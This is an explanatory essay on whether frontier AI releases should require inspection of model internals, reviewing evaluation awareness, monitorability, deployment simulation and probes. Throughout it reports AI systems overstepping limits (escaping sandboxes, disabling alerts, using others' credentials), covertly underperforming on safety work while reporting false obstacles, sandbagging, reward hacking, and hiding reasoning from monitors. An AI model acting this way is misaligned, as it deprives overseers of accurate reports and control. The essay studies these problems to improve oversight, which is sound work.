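# Inspecting a frontier AI model's internals before release, alongside behavioural and external evaluations

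## Release decisions and what it means to inspect a model's internals

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and the company that builds it decides when to release it. That decision is based mostly on behavioural evaluation, in which testers give the model tasks and judge it only by what it writes and does. Some testers work for organisations independent of the developer, and their work is called external evaluation. Several proposals would add internal inspection, which means examining or altering the numbers inside the model to learn what its outputs do not show. The reason is that people know far more about what these models do than about how they do it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the interpretability gap in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals.

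### From training to public release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that restrict what a program can reach. These sandboxes have no live internet connection. OpenAI depends on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on the model's alignment, meaning its disposition to act as its developers intend. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Staff track signs of misbehaviour during a run and use them in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause it, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. On 20 September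 2026, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and reached the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work. They can connect it to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, so a failure can do real damage even before any customer uses the model. Some failures first appear at this stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, which produced failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people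 worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that in one of these incidents, the model had been instructed to keep its benchmark results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

External deployment opens the model to people and organisations outside the company.

Who decides at OpenAI depends on the stage. During research and internal use, staff judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, may review those judgements, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Deployment has a more definite procedure under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. The advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board committee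 oversees the decision. OpenAI said in April 2025 that the advisory group works from two reports, one on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards) and one on the safeguards themselves. The board committee can also halt a release. According to the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice.

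A release gate is a check that someone must complete, or that the model must pass, before the model moves to wider use. OpenAI's three stages leave room for at least two gates, one before employees get the model and one before the public does. The failures of July 2026 surfaced between these two points, so a check only at the second gate would have come too late to prevent them. OpenAI has argued for an even earlier requirement. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, as an aspiration.

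### Weights, activations and written reasoning

A language model breaks text into words or fragments of words and represents each as a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the ones it receives, and the model turns the final result back into text. The weights are the numbers that govern these computations. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the user types. The lists that the layers produce are called activations. There is one list for each layer and each word position, and its contents change with the input.

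The blog Astral Codex Ten offers a small example, a model with only three neurons, where a neuron is one entry in the list. Researchers have the model process many texts about cats, average the activations and get (0.8, 0, 0.35). Suppose now that a neuron in the next layer has the weights (1, 0.5, 2). It multiplies each incoming number by the matching weight and adds the products:

0.8 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.5

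A text about bread might produce (0, 0.6, 0.1), and the same neuron would have the value 0.5. The activations differ between the two cases even though the weights are the same. Real layers add further steps to this sum, and a modern model has millions of neurons and trillions of weights. Even in the toy version, the pattern across all three neurons represents "cat", rather than any single neuron. This is one reason a developer can have every number in a model and still not know what the numbers mean.

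Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model asked "which pet purrs?" might first write that the description fits a cat, and then reply. A test that reads the chain of thought is still a behavioural evaluation, because the model produces that text as output, even though it can look like a view of the model's workings. OpenAI researchers found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors that read the chain of thought detect misbehaviour better than monitors that watch actions alone. They also warned that this advantage may be fragile, since other training methods, other data or larger models could weaken it. OpenAI gives the example of a model that intends to cheat. A monitor can catch the intention if the model writes it down, but has less evidence if the model leaves it out.

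Activations exist in both cases. If the cat pattern appeared in the toy model but its written reasoning never mentioned cats, an inspector would learn something that wasn't in the text. Developers care about more concerning concepts, such as deception or the model's recognition that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

### Who runs the test, and with what access

Discussions of AI testing often confuse who tests a model with what access they have to it. The word "internal" adds to the confusion, because companies use "internal testing" for any test by their own staff, and most such tests don't involve examining the model's internals.

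*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester can choose inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, its activations, its gradients (which measure how a small change in a weight or other internal value would change the output) and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). Grey-box access falls between the two and reveals some internal information. One grey-box arrangement lets an outside auditor run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights, which helps the developer keep the model secure. For a release check, the important distinction is between queries alone and access to activations, gradients or weights, so "white-box" below means any access to these internals,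 full or partial.

Casper and colleagues distinguish all of this from outside-the-box access, which covers source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor can learn a great deal from such material about how a company built a model, but it does not show what the model computes.

Either kind of tester can have either kind of access, and OpenAI's recent practice supplies an example of nearly every pairing.

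A developer can test its own model as a black box. OpenAI ran its GPT-6.2 models on fixed sets of tasks and scored, among other things, whether an agent bypassed an explicit refusal of permission or concealed an obstacle from the user. OpenAI has the weights of these models, but the scores depend only on what the models do.

A developer can also use its white-box access to monitor and test a model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations. Later layers read the model's reasoning and tool use, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The probes are used to catch incidents as they happen. Anthropic came closer to a release check with Claude Mythos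 Preview. It ran a probe for evaluation awareness during its behavioural tests and included the results in the system card, the developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and risks.

Government bodies are the standard example of outsiders with black-box access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The centre's team found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack succeeded about half the time. The team had early access and some knowledge of the system's architecture, but the attack worked on the running product and did not depend on reading the model's activations.

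Outsiders rarely get white-box access. As of early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary external audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in analysing model internals. Its researchers are to monitor and debug training runs and share their findings mainly with OpenAI's own research staff, although Goodfire will publish some. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarked that this looks much like contract work. The criticism is fair as far as release decisions go, because Goodfire's agreement does not include judging whether a model is fit for release.

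The other three assessors show that external evaluators do not always get deep access, since much of what these three receive is outside-the-box material. METR, which evaluates frontier models, can sample checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), training records and monitoring logs. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo Research is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and in early December it was in open dispute with OpenAI over how much of the training process it may examine, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

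### Capability and propensity

Release tests also differ in whether they measure capability, which is what a model can do, or propensity, which is what it tends to do when it is free to choose. One model might be able to break into a bank's computers but never attempt it, while another might routinely exceed its permissions, but too clumsily to cause much harm.

Two OpenAI decisions from 2026 illustrate this distinction, the first concerning capability and the second propensity. In August the company restricted work on Astra, then an upcoming model, because early tests had shown such strong hacking skills that OpenAI could not rule out the highest risk level in its policy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that this level covers models that can find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-defended targets with little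 or no human guidance. In September the company decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because of its conduct. OpenAI's head of safety systems said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users.

The common release tests divide as follows.

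| Type of test | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | Capability | Can the model find and exploit unknown software flaws? |
| Fixed alignment test | Propensity, in constructed situations | Does an agent attack systems outside its task? |
| Monitoring of training and internal use | Propensity, in real work | An agent took an instruction not to send Slack messages as a reason to disable security alerts |
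| Replay of past user conversations | Propensity, in a simulated continuation of real use | How does a new model continue a task that an older one began? |
| Adversarial auditing | Propensity under pressure | Automated auditors altered the task until a model used someone else's credentials |
| Attack on safeguards | Mainly the strength of the protections around the model | The US centre's work on ChatGPT Agent |

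Capability and propensity results can mislead in different ways. A model that passes a capability test has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may have used poor prompts or tools, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. A propensity test measures how often a model misbehaves in the situations that testers built or observed, and its value depends on how well that rate carries over to other situations. OpenAI concedes that nobody can place a model in every possible environment and that its measurements are therefore proxies. Evaluation awareness makes it even harder to infer how a model will behave elsewhere, and OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

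### What an inspection requirement would add

OpenAI says that it bases training and deployment decisions on test results, observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing. Activation probes already contribute to the monitoring. An inspection requirement would make this kind of optional evidence mandatory. Before a model moved to a wider stage of use, someone with white-box access would have to examine or alter its activations or weights to answer a stated question that the behavioural results leave open, and the answer would have to reach the people who decide on release.

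Inspectors might examine a model's internals to learn about its propensities, such as whether it behaved well in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. They might also want to learn about its capabilities, such as whether a low score on a hacking test reflects a real lack of skill or whether a little fine-tuning would bring the skill out. The developer or an outsider could do the inspection, and the existing behavioural and external evaluations would stay in place. A weak inspection rule would require the developer only to carry out the inspection and report the result, while a strong one would block the release if the result were bad enough.

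## The case for requiring internal inspection, and the objections

Whether a model is safe to release depends on what it tends to do as well as on what it can do. Developers learn about its tendencies mainly from behavioural tests, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Its written reasoning does not always show that it recognised the test. Its activations might, which is the argument for requiring someone to examine them before release. There is good evidence that models recognise tests and that their written reasoning is becoming less informative. The evidence that inspection can make up for this is weaker, and the most serious objections concern whether it can.

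### Why capability tests are not enough

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made an early version of the argument in 2023. He sketched a simple scheme in which a developer would first ask whether its next model could cause a catastrophe if it tried. Training could proceed if the answer was no; otherwise, the developer would need evidence that the model would not try. Hubinger doubted that behavioural tests could supply this evidence. He wanted developers to show that they understood what kind of model they had trained and why it had turned out that way, and to meet a stricter standard as models became more capable. At the time, he thought developers could still rely mostly on capability tests, because most models were too weak to do catastrophic harm.

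That reassurance has since weakened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the risk level that the company had been unable to rule out in August. OpenAI still released the model in September 2026, with stronger safeguards. It wrote that it was confident in doing so because alignment tests showed that Astra was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect security and safety restrictions. The case for release therefore relied on evidence about the model's propensities to outweigh its Critical capability rating.

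OpenAI's judgement may well be right. Hubinger himself wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned to him, though he was still very worried about later ones. But the more a release depends on a propensity result, the more it matters whether that result is sound.

Hubinger did not think that judging capabilities required the same kind of understanding, which limits the case for inspection. He reasoned that testers can train a model on the task they want to measure. For example, a developer might collect multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, fine-tune the model on a random half and test it on the other half. The fine-tuning should stop a model from deliberately answering wrongly, unless the model can manipulate its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking. Hubinger expected this to remain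 very difficult until models were well beyond human ability.

The method needs correct answers to train on. Where people cannot produce them, testers have to use reinforcement learning, and a model that deliberately fails every attempt gives them nothing to reward, a tactic called exploration hacking. Testers can reduce the problem by first training the model on weak human examples.

Hubinger's point about capabilities is strong, but it does not remove the need for access. Outside testers need more than black-box access to fine-tune a model, even if nobody interprets its activations. Prompting alone looks like a poor substitute for fine-tuning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly underperform, the model seemed able to evade monitors built to detect sandbagging. Fine-tuning also does little to measure propensities. If testers train a model to copy itself onto other computers, they learn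 whether it can do so, but not whether it would have tried without the training.

### Models that recognise the test

Hubinger doubted propensity tests because a model can check some signs that it is not being tested much more easily than testers can fake them. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but in 2023 nobody could find the factors of RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. A deceptive model could treat every situation as a test until those factors appeared in its input, and testers would be unable to supply them.

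Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

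Models also mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. Apollo Research ran Astra through six environments designed to reveal deception and sabotage. In one of them, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this high level of awareness, and because it had only three days for the work, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

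Later releases have continued the trend. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, more often expressed suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

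A model could recognise a test and behave exactly as it otherwise would, so these rates alone do not show that the results are wrong. The best evidence of an effect comes from an experiment that Apollo and OpenAI ran on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They measured covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The researchers then edited the reasoning that o3 had generated. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper written with the auditing institute AVERI, gives the results:

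| Edit to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove reasoning about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert reasoning about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% |

Removing o3's test-aware reasoning nearly doubled its rate of covert actions, and inserting such reasoning reduced the rate by about a quarter. The two effects were measured against different baselines. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the results show that it affected o3's behaviour, which a correlation alone could not have shown.

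In the same project, OpenAI trained o3 to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming, and the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that the model's greater awareness of being tested might have contributed to the drop.

Apollo and AVERI conclude that evaluators must always assume that a model is aware that it is being tested and that this awareness materially affects any black-box result. The o3 experiment does not support a conclusion that strong. It tested one model from 2025 on tasks designed to elicit covert action, and o3 still acted covertly in 18.6% of cases with the test-aware reasoning inserted.

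Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be available by accident. The model took malicious actions against targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. However, AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting. To interpret such results, testers need to know whether the model believed the situation was real.

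### Reasoning that models do not write down

Developers can search a model's chain of thought for remarks that it has recognised a test, and interpret those runs with caution. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in late 2026 that this method is becoming less dependable. If models always wrote down that they had recognised a test, developers would have little need to look for signs of it in activations.

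Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason the company's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, now considers monitoring activations more urgent.

OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning, which it measures by how much misbehaviour a monitor catches when given only the model's inputs and chain of thought. When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing any reasoning, the model could complete many more tasks than its predecessors could under the same condition. AISI's work suggests that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. When a model writes no reasoning, a monitor can judge only its actions.

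Astra also has more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI tested whether models would alter their reasoning in particular ways when instructed. On reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or fragments of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, Astra used its tools without writing any reasoning.

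OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that most of these findings come from adversarial tests, in which the company pushed the model to evade its monitors. It adds that OpenAI has seen no evidence of Astra concealing reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. The risk may therefore be confined to tasks that a model can do with little written reasoning. OpenAI also expects monitors that see only actions to catch many highly destructive acts. These monitors have much more trouble with sandbagging, because deliberate and honest failure can look the same.

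OpenAI's researchers later noticed that Astra, without any instruction to evade, was adding unnecessary steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. They then built matched coding tasks and described them as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description, according to OpenAI's report, quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the original sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag the behaviour.

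Marcus Williams of OpenAI said the company had no evidence of a strategy. He offered a simpler explanation, that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing them openly. Even if he is right, the written reasoning usually did not show why the work was poor. This is better evidence for inspection than the adversarial tests, because the problem arose in ordinary research.

The loss of legibility might be reversible. OpenAI is investigating why Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, and hopes to reverse the change in future models. Success would considerably weaken the case for inspection. But so far the trend has continued, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called it "very valid" to worry that models could learn to disable or completely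 evade monitors (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). OpenAI says activation monitoring is one of the alternatives it is investigating.

### What internals could add

Casper and colleagues compare black-box auditing to judging a piece of software without reading or modifying its source code. A model accepts too many possible inputs for auditors to try them all, so they must guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

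White-box access gives auditors other ways to search for failures. With gradients, they can calculate which change to an input would push the model most strongly towards a forbidden answer, instead of trying thousands of prompts. They can also fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities, or use interpretability tools, which translate internal computations into terms people can understand. While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google argued that checking inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Their own case for white-box access is strongest for gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning, which can expose a failure without showing its cause.

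In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likens behavioural tests for deception to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them. The answers may be informative, but they are unreliable. He hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to address what they found and scan it again, much as doctors use MRI scans before and after treatment. He expects such scans to become a key part of testing and deploying the most capable models.

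Amodei acknowledged that interpretability still needed much more work, and thought it was too early to make scans compulsory. Anthropic had identified over 30 million features, or internal patterns that correspond to concepts, in the mid-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet, but he estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, although he was highly confident only that this would happen within five to ten years.

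Apollo and AVERI make a narrower claim about test awareness. They argue that safety training can stop a model from expressing a bad goal without removing the model's internal representation of it, and that training suppresses outputs more easily than signals in activations. Both points are plausible because training mostly targets a model's outputs, but they could stop being true if a developer also trained its models to satisfy its probes.

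Apollo and AVERI's main example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used probes and a tool that translates activations into words, and found unverbalised awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for verbalised awareness. If the tools were accurate, someone reading only the model's text would have missed most of this awareness. Anthropic has also suppressed internal representations of test awareness in two models and seen some forms of misbehaviour increase, which suggests that these representations affect how the models behave.

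### Whether inspection can find deception

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies model internals, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He rejects that view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He calls the usual argument for that view an isolated demand for rigour, because its supporters hold behavioural tests to a standard they do not apply to interpretability.

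Nanda notes that even the best interpretability tools make errors, and points to superposition, in which models tend to store many concepts in overlapping patterns of neurons. An inspector who finds no sign of deception may still have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule it out. Nanda concludes that neither interpretability nor black-box testing is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against AI far smarter than people.

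One commenter on the essay suggested avoiding the problem of proving a negative by running only the part of a model that researchers understood. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the rest, along with anything hidden there. Another commenter replied that existing explanations accounted for roughly 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they covered. The proposal has little bearing on release checks today.

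Hubinger recognised that his standard of understanding faces a similar difficulty. He considered causal scrubbing, in which researchers test an explanation of a model's behaviour by scrambling the parts of the model that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the behaviour stays the same. A developer could pass by declaring every part relevant, because there would be nothing left to scramble. Hubinger called the lack of a good measure of understanding a critical open problem.

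Nanda also expects more from black-box methods than many supporters of inspection do. He suggests setting traps for the model, asking many copies the same question and looking for inconsistencies, and editing the chain of thought so that the model concludes it is not in a test. The o3 experiment used the same kind of editing. Apollo and AVERI cite the experiment as a reason for deeper access, because an outsider cannot edit the reasoning through an ordinary connection. The experiment is strong evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour, but it did not involve reading any activations, so it is not evidence that inspectors can find that recognition inside the model.

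Another commenter thought Nanda's comparison was too generous to black-box methods. Researchers had tested these methods on experimental models with little training to polish their outputs, whereas companies train their products intensively to seem friendly. A commercial model's internals might therefore be more reliable evidence than its outputs. Others prefer restrictions that would work regardless of the model's intentions. These are valuable too, but containment can also fail, as it did in September 2026, when a faulty network setting let a model reach the internet.

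The best reply to Nanda is that a release check can be useful without being highly reliable, and he largely agrees. He wants to use interpretability alongside other methods, where it can provide evidence whose errors differ from those of behavioural tests. Suppose behavioural tests miss a deceptive model 30% of the time and inspection misses it 50% of the time. If the two fail independently, both miss it only 15% of the time. If inspection misses every model that fools the behavioural tests, the combined figure stays at 30% and inspection adds nothing. The value of requiring inspection therefore depends on how often each method fails and whether they fail in different cases.

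Nanda's objection rules out treating a clean inspection result as proof that a model is honest, but it is much weaker against positive findings. For example, strong signs of test awareness in runs where the model behaved well would give a developer reason to doubt those runs and test further.

Research teams have moved towards this more modest use. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how his team went from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where it can measure success. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a simple technique that works. Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand models fully to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A requirement written in 2026 could reasonably cover a narrow question about a model, but hardly Amodei's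 full scan.

### Replaying real conversations instead

If models recognise tests because tests look artificial, developers could make the tests more realistic. Williams and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with a method called deployment simulation. They take a random sample of past conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, from users who allow this. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. OpenAI uses the counts as forecasts, which it can check against real use after release.

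The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. On the categories that allowed a comparison, it scored 92%, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests, which were built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

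The forecasts did less well against the simple assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was no lower. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

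The method greatly reduced test awareness. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of awareness, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. The method is the most serious challenge to the case for inspection, because it reduces test awareness directly and produces predictions that anyone with the data can check. It also counts against Apollo and AVERI's advice to assume awareness in every black-box test.

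Deployment simulation can still miss failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 9.5% chance of catching it. Old conversations are also a poor guide to what a model will do with tools and powers that no earlier model had. Inspection would help with such failures only if the model's internals showed some sign of them in ordinary situations, which supporters would have to demonstrate.

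Simulation is harder for agents, whose actions affect files, websites and other programs. OpenAI cannot safely let an unreleased model act on live systems to test it, so a second language model simulates the responses of the first model's tools. In a study of OpenAI employees' coding tasks, a judge model compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no special help, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had the original conversation, the matching code and other aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

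OpenAI used this technique on 54,218 past coding tasks before releasing Astra. Monitors flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had shown test awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

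That answers the worry about awareness well, as far as written reasoning can. OpenAI could set aside only the runs in which its models had put their awareness into words, and its monitor also relied on their written reasoning to judge misbehaviour. Running a probe for test awareness on the same replayed tasks would check the remaining runs. This would require white-box access, but not a complete account of how the model works.

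## Reading a model's internal states

Researchers have three main ways to read activations without altering them. A linear probe scores one concept that the inspector chose beforehand. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into many patterns, which a person or another model then labels. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in English, so the inspector does not need to know in advance what to look for. However, unlike a probe's score, the description can include plausible details that were never in the activation.

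### Linear probes

To build a probe for evaluation awareness, an inspector can write pairs of prompts that match except that one prompt in each pair states that the model is undergoing a test. The inspector runs the model on all of them, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. In a toy model with three neurons, the test prompts might average (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and the controls (0.1, 0.2, 0.8). The difference is a direction, usually written w:

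w = (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) − (0.1, 0.2, 0.8) = (0.8, 0, −0.4)

The second neuron has the same average in both groups, so its weight is zero. Researchers call this method difference in means. They can also fit w by logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best separate labelled examples.

The probe then scores any new activation h with the formula w·h + b. The dot stands for the same multiplying and adding that a neuron does with its weights. The constant b sets where zero falls. Here b = −0.16 puts zero halfway between the two averages. If the model's activation during a safety test is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the score is

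0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.28

The two averages score 0.40 and −0.40, so this activation is well within the test side. To convert the score into a probability, an inspector has to compare scores with those of known cases.

A transcript can have thousands of word positions, each with its own score, and the inspector has to pool these scores into one. Suppose four positions score −0.3, 0.9, −0.2 and −0.4. The mean is 0, the maximum is 0.9 and the last score is −0.4, so the same transcript can look neutral, strongly positive or negative depending on the pooling rule. The maximum catches a concept that appears only briefly, but longer transcripts have more chances to cause a false alarm. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each position. With weights of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the pooled score would be 0.54. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, cites earlier experiments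 in which attention probes did at least as well as mean and last-position probes, and last-position probes did worst.

Probes take little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. Their main weakness is that they depend on the contrast between the two sets of prompts used to build them. If the test prompts look like exams and the controls look like chats, the probe may learn to detect exam format and then give a high score to a real student's homework question. This mistake is likely, since Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 relied on such formatting features to tell tests from real use. Closely matched prompts reduce the risk. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes test-awareness directions for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that came from a prompt stating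 that the model was undergoing testing and a matched control.

Before a release, probes are best suited to precise questions. One is whether the model represented its situation as a test in runs where it behaved well and wrote nothing about tests. Another is whether an agent that exceeded its permissions did so knowingly. A probe built from examples of permitted and forbidden actions could help show whether the agent represented the action as forbidden at the time or had misread its instructions.

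### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking is cheating on the measure of success, for example by stealing an answer key or exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a direction in activations that accompanies this behaviour. The researchers found the direction by difference in means on simple synthetic code examples, and built probes to detect reward hacking while agents work.

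They also checked what the direction represents by finding the internet passages that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast in speed tests but not in ordinary use. Another described a program for turning aerial photographs into street maps that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither passage contains code, so the direction seems to represent gaming a measure in general rather than a quirk of the synthetic examples.

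Goodfire studied three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. The behaviour it describes includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions after being told to solve the problem independently. Much of this is milder than breaking into a company to find the answers, but it still matters for release decisions because a model's score may overstate its ability if it copies solutions from memory.

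According to Goodfire, the probes catch hacks that chain-of-thought monitors miss and generalise well beyond their training data. These claims are comparative, and a release gate would also need absolute figures for the share of hacks the probe detects and the share of honest runs it wrongly flags. The false alarm rate is easy to overlook on benchmarks like these. If 96% of runs contain a hack, a detector that flags every run is right 96% of the time, even though it wrongly flags every honest run.

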